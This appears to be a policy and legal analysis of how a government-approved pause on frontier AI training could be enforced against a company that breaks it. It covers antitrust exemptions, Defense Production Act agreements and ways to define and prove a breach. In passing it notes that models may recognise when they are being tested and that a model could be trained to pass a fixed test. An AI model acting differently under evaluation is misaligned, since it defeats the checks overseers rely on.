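# Enforcing a government-approved AI pause when a company that signed it breaks it

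## What government approval of an AI pause means, and what defection would look like

A sanctioned pause is an agreement among AI developers to halt or slow specified work, with a government's approval or protection. That work is usually the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies build in close competition. A company that joins the agreement is a signatory, and it defects if it resumes the restricted work, whether in secret, in open breach or after withdrawing.

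Companies that favor a pause want it to be joint, because a company that stops alone mostly lets another take the lead. They want the government involved because a joint pause among competitors can look much like a cartel to a court. In 2026 several large American AI companies raised this problem with the federal government, and the debate that followed was mostly about whether they could lawfully sign such an agreement. There was much less discussion of what anyone could do to a company that signed and then resumed work.

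### Why competitors need permission to pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning that no justification counts once the plaintiff proves the agreement exists. These include price-fixing and output limits, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or sell less. A pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, therefore describes the coordinated pause as the form of safety collaboration most likely to raise antitrust problems.

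The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead uses the example of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models until the failed model meets defined safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, a plaintiff has little to sue over, because section 1 requires an agreement. If each company signs its own contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact among the companies, although one company's failed test still halts another's work. If the companies formally agree with one another to pause, they risk per se treatment.

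Commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection would make a pause hold, but as Felstead points out, they are also evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are. A lawyer who wants to keep a client safe under current law therefore has reason to strike out the clauses that an enforcer would later need.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not work as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored AI pause, since the harms it is meant to prevent could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. But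 a company's general counsel has to plan for years of litigation before a court decides that question. Successful plaintiffs collect treble damages (three times their proven loss). Class actions follow, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

### Shield or penalty

Government approval might remove the liability just described, or it might create a penalty for a signatory that breaks the agreement. These are easy to confuse, because a government-backed pause sounds like one the government will enforce.

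An antitrust defense blocks suits by subscribers, rivals and attorneys general claiming that the pause agreement unlawfully restrains competition. It doesn't give anyone grounds to sue a company that defects. Defection doesn't violate antitrust law either, because a company that resumes training is competing, which is what the Sherman Act exists to protect. The penalty has to come from another source, such as a contract term, money posted in advance, a court order or a government command.

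American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that antitrust law forbids, so signatories that want to sue a defector for breach of contract must first resolve the antitrust problem. Antitrust protection does not itself penalize a defector, but it can make private enforcement possible.

Approval could take several forms:

- Agency guidance consists of published statements by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on how they would judge a type of collaboration. A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to companies that ask about a specific plan, a process that ProMarket has recommended for AI companies working together on security. Guidance and letters describe the agencies' own views and do not bind private plaintiffs or states.
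- A section 708 agreement is a voluntary industry agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry for national defense. A federal official, the sponsor, proposes and administers it, and companies that act within it gain an antitrust defense.
- A statutory exemption is an act of Congress that puts specified agreements beyond the reach of antitrust law. It binds the courts, so it can defeat private suits as well as federal ones.
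- A White House accord is a public set of commitments that company heads sign with the president. With no statute behind it, it has political weight and leaves everyone's legal liability where it was.

The two agencies currently offer little guidance. In its final weeks, the previous administration withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) noted in comments to the agencies' later inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that new guidance could signal rule-of-reason treatment for safety work. Some practitioners think the gap in protection is smaller. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes already offer varying degrees of protection and that companies have more room to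 coordinate than the talk of a waiver suggests. That may well be true of sharing test results, but it seems less likely for a binding agreement to stop training.

A law ordering developers to stop would differ from everything on the list. Companies that obey a binding mandate are not conspiring, as Felstead observes, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear and there would be no agreement between companies for the government to approve.

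### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the request that drew the most attention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Coordination among companies raises antitrust issues, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and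 Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

This was a request for less than a pause. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting model training, and a waiver for conversations might not cover a contract to stop training. The essay appeared on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. But two days later, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that the company was asking Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law.

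President Donald Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation, and he has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The companies asked both federal regulators and Congress for an antitrust exemption. The administration regarded the request as an attempt by the leading companies to fortify their position, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had accused Amodei in August of wanting "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), but he was complaining about regulation, before the companies made the antitrust request. Critics of corporate power also objected to the exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) called a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

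Private plaintiffs acted faster than any of the officials. On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through the essay and the replies of September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Their case is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement, since executives can praise one another's ideas in public without promising each other anything. A signed pause would prove that there was one. Friendly statements from the Justice Department would not be enough to protect the companies, because subscribers can sue without the Department's permission. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies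 seeking an exemption or regulation from the government.

Congress was already working on an exemption before the essay appeared. In June Representative Bob Latta offered one in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 13 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar text as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which keeps an amendment available without a vote on it. The senators then introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on July 23, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). In September Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*,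 reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, and that the effort mattered more now that Washington was arguing about AI safety.

Whether a pause qualifies could depend on which text applies. Both amendments protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI work. Only the separate bill expressly protects companies that "enter into agreements" to do so, and it covers limits on training, development and release. The companies must be acting to reduce a listed risk, and any other purpose must be insubstantial. The listed risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such outcomes likely. Before starting, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice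 Department's Antitrust Division, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.

The companies need not wait for the Department's answer, so "approval" overstates what it would be giving. The exemption is also an affirmative defense. Subscribers could still sue, and each company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents these burdens as safeguards against abuse and lists Google among the bill's supporters. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) defend the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

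The U.S. Senate bill sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks the agreement. The Attorney General may seek injunctions, but only against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The notices are exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders could not compare a company's conduct with its commitments unless the signatories published the terms.

An antitrust exemption was still an open question on November 17, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views. Most opposed an exemption and wanted guidance, for instance through prompt business review letters. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, guidance would be a weak legal basis for an outright pause. One respondent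 who opposed an exemption said it would be better to regulate developers in advance, the only one of these proposals that would bind a company against its will.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to maintain "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the findings of internal and external auditors. The text adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

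Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name an overseer and an oversight committee of about ten people. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described the standards as voluntary. The reported terms include no penalty, no antitrust waiver and no promise to slow or pause anything. Earlier the same day, Trump had said the government would not limit AI development. The accord therefore neither commits companies to a pause nor protects them from antitrust claims if they agree to one. Whether an agency could hold a company to it as a public promise is a separate question.

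The accord's provisions could still help, because an external auditor who reports to a board committee might notice a forbidden training run. But the accord creates no duty to tell the other companies, and a board that wanted the run to continue could ignore the auditor's report.

### The case of Firm D

A hypothetical case makes the enforcement tools easier to compare. Five companies, Firms A to E, sign a government-approved pause, agreeing to suspend a defined class of training runs for six months. Firm D restarts such a run during the pause (day 0), and the other four learn of it on day 45. D expects to gain $10 billion if it finishes before they do.

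Given these numbers, any remedy should be judged on its expected financial cost to D and its speed. D has no financial reason to comply if it expects defection to cost less than $10 billion. A, B, C and E have already lost 45 days when they find out, and every week of legal argument lengthens D's lead. Switching off D's computers on day 45 would not completely undo the damage, because developers save copies of a model during training. Unless the remedy also covered those copies, D could keep its half-trained model and resume training when the pause ends.

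In the basic version, D breaches the pause secretly while assuring the others that it is complying, and the 45 days are how long it takes somebody to notice. Enforcement then depends on detecting and proving the breach, and D's false assurances may become a separate wrong.

D could also breach openly by announcing on day 0 that it is training again. Nobody would have to detect the breach, so the 45-day delay would disappear. The dispute would then be about what the agreement means. D might argue that its run falls outside the defined class, or that Firm B broke the terms first. Or it might concede the breach and offer to pay whatever the contract requires, which would be rational if the sum is well under $10 billion.

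D could also withdraw by notice, if the agreement allows it. It would send a letter, wait out any notice period and restart training. Since D would have broken no promise, remedies for breach wouldn't apply. The practical result for A, B, C and E would be nearly the same as in an open breach, because a competitor would be training while they remained paused. But they would get warning, and perhaps the chance to restart at the same time.

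Suppose the five had paused under the Schiff–Banks bill. D's training would violate no antitrust law, so the Attorney General would have no grounds under the bill for an injunction against it. D might lose its own antitrust defense, because a company that trained in secret would struggle to prove good faith. A court would then have to decide whether an agreement can be lawful for four of its members and unlawful for the fifth. Even if subscribers won that point, their claim would be for the harm the pause did to them, an amount unrelated to D's $10 billion.

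The bill could even work against the companies that kept their word. It does not protect them from an injunction if the Attorney General shows that their coordinated restraint is reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. If D kept training, an Attorney General who opposed the pause could make that argument. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The government would then be asking a court to release A, B, C and E from the pause while D continued training.

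## What a Defense Production Act agreement lets a signatory do

A president could approve an AI pause without waiting for Congress to pass the Schiff–Banks bill, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4558) already provides a route to approval, with an antitrust defense. It involves officials much more closely than the bill would, since they chair the drafting meetings, keep transcripts and can inspect the companies' records. But under the current rules a company can leave such an agreement by writing a letter, and section 708 sets no fine for a company that stays in and breaks it.

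### How the government approves an agreement

Approval and supervision run as follows:

1. The president finds that the national defense, or the programs that prepare the country for it, may face a direct threat. Officials whom the Senate has confirmed can then take on the work of seeking an agreement, if the president delegates it to them.
2. The official who takes on the work, the sponsor, consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's permission to begin.
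3. The sponsor chairs the meetings that develop the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman attend or send delegates. The sponsor announces each meeting a week ahead, keeps a verbatim transcript and admits the public, except where the discussion would involve matters such as classified information or trade secrets.
4. The sponsor approves the text, certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for the national defense, and sends a copy to Congress.
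5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose.
6. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the officials can renew it by making the certification and the finding again. While it runs, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman must monitor whether participants are keeping to its terms.

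The Attorney General's finding looks like the hardest to obtain for a pause, because an agreement among the leading developers to stop work restrains competition about as much as any agreement can. The Antitrust Division would have to conclude that shared safety tests, or separate promises by each company, would not be enough. The published finding can be brief, though. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), which cleared a revised agreement among nuclear fuel companies that April, describes the companies' committees and then states the conclusion in the words of the statute, without discussing alternatives.

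Monitoring is the closest thing to enforcement in section 708. Participants must keep their records on the agreement, including their communications with one another, for five years, and must agree in writing to let officials inspect and copy them. If the monitors discover a breach, section 708 does not authorize them to fine the company or ask a court to make it comply. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can modify or terminate the agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman.

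Subsection (m) lets a court issue injunctions, but only against official secrecy. Someone who thinks officials have wrongly closed a meeting or withheld a transcript can complain to the federal district court in Washington, which reviews the decision afresh and can order the records released. That could help outsiders learn what the signatories promised, which the confidential notices under the Schiff–Banks bill would not let them do. The subsection does not let the court issue an injunction against a participant that ignores the agreement.

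Setting up an agreement takes months even when officials hurry. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced a public meeting on a pandemic supply agreement on May 12, 2020, and published the final text on August 17. For nuclear fuel, President Trump ordered officials to seek an agreement on May 23, 2025. The Department of Energy says the companies first met on October 23, and it published a draft on November 17. The Federal Register (2025) published the Antitrust Division's notice on the agreement on December 19. The antitrust defense covers talks to develop an agreement, but it probably wouldn't protect companies that paused together before the agreement was approved.

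### Whether an agreement to hold back qualifies

Congress designed section 708 to help the government get more of what it needs in an emergency, whereas companies joining a pause would be agreeing to produce less. The section's heading still refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", and officials have used the section for tankers, medical supplies and nuclear fuel.

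The provision's current text is broader than its heading. Until 2009, an agreement had to serve the country's defense through preparedness programs and extra productive capacity. Congress then replaced that wording with "national defense", which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president who believed that the next generation of models could help attackers disable power grids could probably make the required finding, since the Act requires only that conditions "may pose" a direct threat. The finding doesn't need much formality either. In the preamble to its rule on these agreements, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Department of Energy reasoned that Trump had "effectively" made the finding by signing the nuclear fuel order.

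The department's preamble also lists the global race to dominate AI among the national security challenges behind the order. This suggests that approving a pause would be politically difficult, because an official would have to argue nearly the opposite, that the speed of the race is itself the threat.

Opponents would also have some legal arguments. FEMA's general rule for these agreements, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981; part 332 in the Code of Federal Regulations), still describes their purpose in the pre-2009 words about expanding capacity. A regulation can't narrow the statute, but subscribers suing the companies would quote the rule.

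A plaintiff could also argue that the antitrust defense no longer covers leaving computers idle, because that is an omission. The defense covered any "act or omission to act" that carried out an agreement until 1991, when Congress changed the wording to "action taken". This seems the weaker reading, because another part of section 708 ends the immunity for any "act or omission" after an agreement terminates, which would make little sense if the immunity had never covered omissions. The Maritime Administration, the federal agency for merchant shipping, was still using the older wording in a draft tanker agreement in the Federal Register (2007). A drafter could reduce the risk by writing the pause as a list of actions, such as shutting down named training runs and reporting on the use of the chips.

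A willing administration could probably make a pause fit the Defense Production Act. If a court later disagreed, the companies would suffer for it, because they would have signed an agreement to stop competing and would have no antitrust defense.

### Leaving by letter

Part 332 lets any party "terminate his participation in the agreement upon written notice to the sponsor". It requires no reason, permission or waiting period, and it makes no exception for a company already in breach.

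The Energy Department's 2025 rule, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (part 821 of the Code of Federal Regulations), includes the same right, with notice going to the Secretary of Energy. But it applies only to agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies, so an AI pause would come under part 332 unless its sponsor issued a new rule.

The right to withdraw comes from the regulations, so a new rule might limit it. Section 708 lists what the rules must contain, including the government's power to terminate an agreement, but the list doesn't mention participants leaving. A sponsor could propose, with the Attorney General's approval, a rule for AI agreements that held each signatory for a fixed term. The Energy Department's experience suggests this need not be slow, because it issued its rule in interim form and held a 30-day comment period during the delay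 before the rule took effect.

The difficulty is the word "voluntary", which section 708 uses throughout. A company that freely accepts a six-month term has volunteered in the ordinary sense, as it does when it signs a lease. But a company that wanted to leave in month three would argue that an agreement it cannot leave is compulsory, and that Congress put compulsory powers elsewhere in the Act. Forty-five years of rules that let companies leave freely would support that argument. Even if the company lost, section 708 provides no penalty for breaching the agreement.

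Under the existing rule, the signatories could try adding a notice period for withdrawal. They could not abolish the right to leave, because Part 332 voids any term of an agreement that is "contrary to or inconsistent with" it. A short delay is probably safe, because FEMA's pandemic agreement has one and operates under the same rule. "Upon written notice" can mean that a company leaves by giving notice, without specifying when its withdrawal takes effect. That reading gets harder to defend as the notice period grows. In a six-month pause, a six-month notice period would eliminate the right to leave, and a court would have good reason to strike out the notice period.

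### Exit terms in existing agreements

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) brought together companies that made or distributed medical supplies. Participants could withdraw at any time with at least 15 calendar days' written notice, but they still had to meet obligations they had already incurred. FEMA would tell the other participants the withdrawal date. If the government changed the agreement and a company said it would leave because of the change, the company did not have to carry out the new requirements. Under the same terms, the sponsor of an AI pause could not tighten it halfway through and hold an unwilling signatory to the stricter version.

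FEMA and the Attorney General could each remove a participant at any time. Removal penalizes a company that wants to stay, because members of a supply committee learn about demand, have a say in how the government responds to shortages, and can coordinate with competitors under antitrust protection. A company that has decided to resume training during a pause wants to leave the agreement, and removal would do for it what it could have done itself by sending a withdrawal letter.

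Some duties can continue after a company leaves an agreement. In May 2021 FEMA published four plans of action (documented methods for implementing an existing agreement) covering test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases. Under the test-kit plan in the Federal Register (2021), a company that withdrew still had duties about information it had shared or received. An AI agreement could copy this and forbid a departing company from using what it had learned about its rivals' models or security. This would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a training run.

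The Voluntary Tanker Agreement commits tanker companies to provide ships to the military in a war or national emergency. Under the Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022), a company can withdraw by giving written notice with a specific date. It must still fulfil obligations it incurred before that date, and it keeps its antitrust defense while it does so.

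The same clause probably could not hold an AI company to the rest of a pause after it withdraws. The other signatories would argue that each company incurred a six-month obligation on the day it signed and must complete it even after withdrawing. A tanker company that has committed a ship to a voyage can finish the voyage and then leave, but a pause doesn't divide into separate commitments like voyages. If the entire promise survives withdrawal, the right to withdraw has no effect, and part 332 would probably void the clause to that extent. The drafters of these agreements were clearly thinking of companies that do things together. FEMA's participants, for instance, had to "cease all activities" under the agreement once they left. The main activity under a pause agreement is refraining from training, so ceasing it would mean resuming training.

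A separate statute does keep some companies in the tanker agreement. Owners who receive payments under the Tanker Security Program, a federal subsidy, must keep their subsidized ships in the agreement until the date on which the subsidy contract would have ended. The president can also authorize the government to requisition ships from companies outside the agreement. Under the 2007 draft, a company that withdrew could become subject again to the Defense Department's Sealift Readiness Program. By contrast, an AI company that left a pause would currently have no duty to pause.

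The nuclear fuel consortium has even less to hold a member. Membership is free and open to any US company in the nuclear fuel cycle, with the Energy Department's approval. Under part 821, a member can leave by writing to the Secretary, and the rule contains no penalty for leaving or for breaking the agreement. This may be adequate for the consortium, because its members mostly want the larger domestic fuel supply that the agreement is meant to produce, but an AI pause has to bind a company even when it most wants to break it.

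### Who holds the defenses

Subsection (j) gives each company its own defense against federal antitrust suits, civil or criminal, and against suits under similar state laws. The company must prove that its action carried out an approved agreement and fell within the agreement's scope, and that it complied with section 708, the rules, and the agreement's terms. It must also prove that the president or a designated official "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. The plaintiff can still defeat the defense by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

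The test is whether "such person" kept to the terms, so one signatory's breach does not in itself deprive the others of protection. The Act is therefore clearer than the Schiff–Banks bill about what happens when four companies honor an agreement and a fifth does not.

The compliant companies still depend on the government's diligence. If the sponsor failed to notice a forbidden training run for weeks, subscribers could argue that nobody had actively supervised the pause, which would threaten all the signatories. The compliant companies would also take a risk if they improvised a response, such as agreeing among themselves to stop selling computing power to the defector or to restart together on a date they chose. Unless the agreement already provided for those steps, or the sponsor changed it first, the companies would be acting outside its scope and without a defense.

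Subsection (o) provides a separate defense in contract cases, for a company whose breach was "caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. If a developer had promised a customer a new model by June and missed the date because of the pause, it could raise this defense against the customer, though it would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as possible. It is uncertain whether the defense would succeed, because Section 708 does not define an emergency and companies might well pause as a precaution, before anything has gone wrong.

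The contract defense in subsection (o) excuses a company that breaks other contracts in order to keep the pause. A company that resumes training is not carrying out the agreement, so it cannot use the defense to excuse that breach. The other signatories cannot use the defense against that company or base a claim for damages on it.

### What losing the antitrust defense would cost

Losing protection from treble damages is a weak penalty for a company that breaks the pause, because once the company openly resumes training, it is competing again and mostly no longer needs that protection.

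Before it defected, the company stopped work by agreement with its rivals, and subscribers might sue over those weeks. If it withdrew properly, it should still have the defense for that period. Part 332 ends the immunity for what companies do after an agreement terminates, which implies that it still covers what they did before, and the Maritime Administration's text expressly preserves the defense for obligations that a company incurred before leaving. A company that broke the terms is in a weaker position, because a plaintiff could argue that it did not act "in accordance with the terms" and should lose the defense altogether. But subsection (j) applies to "any action taken", so a court would more likely examine the company's actions one at a time and protect the period when it did pause.

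Secret defection carries a larger risk. In antitrust law, a member of a conspiracy can remain liable for what the other members do until it withdraws. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court recognized withdrawal where a member acts against the conspiracy's aims and communicates this in a way likely to reach the others. A company that trains in secret while assuring its rivals that it has stopped is telling them the opposite. Subscribers could argue that it was still a party to the agreement, that the agreement was still restraining the others, and that the company had forfeited its own defense by breaking the terms. The Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that an antitrust defendant cannot make its fellow conspirators share the damages, so the defector might have to pay for the whole group's restraint alone while the companies that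 complied relied on their defenses.

This is a real legal risk for the defector, though no court has decided whether the other signatories' protected conduct can count as part of a conspiracy for which the defector must pay. The damages also look too small to deter a company with a great deal to gain. The court triples the award, so if subscribers can prove a harm of *H* and have a probability *p* of winning, the expected damages are 3*pH*. To match a gain of $10 billion, *H* would have to be about $3.3 billion if the subscribers were certain to win, and about $33 billion if they had a one-in-ten chance.

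If 100 million people each paid $20 a month across the five companies, they would pay $3 billion in 45 days. Even if a court found that the pause had made every subscription worthless, the trebled award would be $9 billion. Claims by business customers or a longer period would raise the total. But the harm to subscribers would be a small fraction of what they paid, because they would still have the existing models and would get a better one some weeks later.

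### Firm D under section 708

Assume that the five firms have signed their pause under part 332, with FEMA's 15-day notice period.

If D withdraws by notice, it writes to the sponsor 15 days before day 0 and restarts its training run on time. It has broken no promise and keeps its defense for the weeks when it paused. A, B, C and E get at most 15 days' warning, and possibly less, because D's letter goes to the sponsor and part 332 sets no deadline for telling the others. D can use the notice period to get its data and chips ready.

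An open breach differs from lawful withdrawal by about two weeks. D can announce on day 0 that it is training and send its withdrawal letter the same morning, which limits the breach to the 15 days before the withdrawal takes effect. If the agreement had no notice period, there would hardly be a breach. Because withdrawing lawfully delays D so little, D has good reason to do it unless it wants to keep the other firms from knowing that it is training.

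If D breaks the pause in secret, it does value the agreement. Its rivals stay paused for 45 days while it trains, and its antitrust exposure builds up during that time. Once they find out, D can send a withdrawal letter on day 45 and be out of the agreement by day 60. It keeps its half-trained model and has no need to stop training after that. The sponsor might remove D earlier, but that would free it sooner. The Attorney General could inspect D's records and conclude that D had broken the terms, but section 708 would not let the Attorney General fine D or have a court halt the run.

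The Attorney General could also terminate the agreement. That would free A, B, C and E to catch up, but the antitrust defense would immediately stop covering new conduct. Any of the four that still wanted to pause together would need a new approval first. If the agreement stays in force, each of them can leave on the same terms as D, and the threat that all four will leave may be the strongest deterrent that section 708 offers. D's $10 billion depends on finishing first. If D must give 15 days' notice and the others can all be training again soon after D starts, its lead may be only days, whereas a secret run gives it at least 45 days. Forcing D to stop would take something outside section 708, such as a private contract among the five or the compulsory powers in Title I of the same Act.

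## Defining a breach and proving that it happened

Before anyone can penalize a signatory for breaking a pause, someone must prove the breach, and how hard that is depends largely on how the drafters write the agreement. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead). An enforcer would also need a precise definition of the restricted work and a list of the records each signatory must produce.

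Firm D's agreement lasts six months, so everyone knows when it ends. A pause that lasted until models were safe enough would be harder to enforce, because a company could resume work and claim that it had met the condition. The agreement's "defined class of training runs" is easier to dispute than its end date. A developer runs many experiments at once and keeps adjusting finished models, so D could describe a forbidden run as an experiment or an adjustment to an existing model.

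The signatories could agree to supply a list of their data centers and rented computing capacity, logs of the jobs run on their chips, and regular statements signed by an executive. The logs would probably be the best evidence, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks.

### Computing power, test results or waiting time

Drafters could define the restricted work by how much computation it uses. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach California's threshold in about 29 days.

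If the agreement forbids exceeding the limit, Firm D can train lawfully until day 29 and is in breach for only 16 of the 45 days before the others find out. If it forbids starting a run that will exceed the limit, the breach begins on day 0, but the others have to prove what D was planning. D could also split one run into several, or argue that computation spent generating training data doesn't count. As training methods improve, a run below the limit may produce a model as capable as the ones the signatories meant to prevent.

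A rule based on test results is closer to the danger. For example, the signatories might stop work on any model that shows a defined level of skill at cyberattacks. But OpenAI, in its advice on third-party evaluations, points out that performance depends on the test environment and the surrounding setup as well as on the model. Better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to a Hugging Face executive cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). D could therefore pass a test because the setup was poor, and its rivals would call the test a sham. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, a problem that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of testing only a finished model. Skills relevant to AI research, at least,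 are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

Companies can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether they have reached it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If a pause had been due to start at 2, Anthropic and its rivals could have argued in good faith for weeks about whether it should begin.

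Waiting periods are easier to check because they depend on dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI largely by itself. One possible limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. Lawyers would still argue about when the wait begins, since a model improves gradually and staff may use it before its training ends. They would also argue about what counts as helping, because developers already use models to write much of their code.

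Registration would avoid some of these disputes. Signatories could agree to declare every run above a low threshold before starting it, and to treat an undeclared run as a breach whatever its purpose or eventual size. An adjudicator could then compare D's job logs with the register, without having to study D's code or test its model.

### Coordinated pausing and its versions

Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other companies must also stop work on similar models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists duties beyond stopping training: the developer of the failed model must also stop fine-tuning it, and every developer must stop deploying similar models and publishing related research. Before work resumes, researchers analyze the capability and the developers put safety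 precautions in place.

Whether a firm has breached the pause would often depend on what "similar" means. Firm B may not know enough about D's model to say whether it resembles the one that failed, and D has a strong incentive to say that it doesn't.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what a developer promises and therefore in what an enforcer could prove.

| Version | What binds the developer | What would count as a breach | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
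|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Nothing, since there is no promise | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | Skipping a test, hiding a failure or continuing to work | Considerable, with a risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with one auditor, who tests every developer's frontier models | Continuing to work after the auditor's notice | Lower than for a pausing agreement |
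| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | Disobeying it | None for complying |

The mutual auditor version would produce the clearest evidence, because one organization would hold the test results and know when it told each developer to stop. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Such tests would also leave less to argue about after an alleged breach, although developers could more easily train a model to pass a fixed test.

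METR has come closest to this role. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That pilot assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies, and no pause depended on the result.

Felstead warns that enforceable terms also help plaintiffs prove an unlawful agreement, and this applies most strongly to the pausing agreement. Subscribers suing the signatories could use a register of training runs and a duty to report failed tests as evidence. But section 708's antitrust defense gives the drafters a reason to want exact terms and good records, because a company using the defense has to prove that it complied with the agreement's terms. Government approval could therefore make a breach easier to prove, even though it adds no penalty for one.

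### What embedded evaluators may see, publish and withhold

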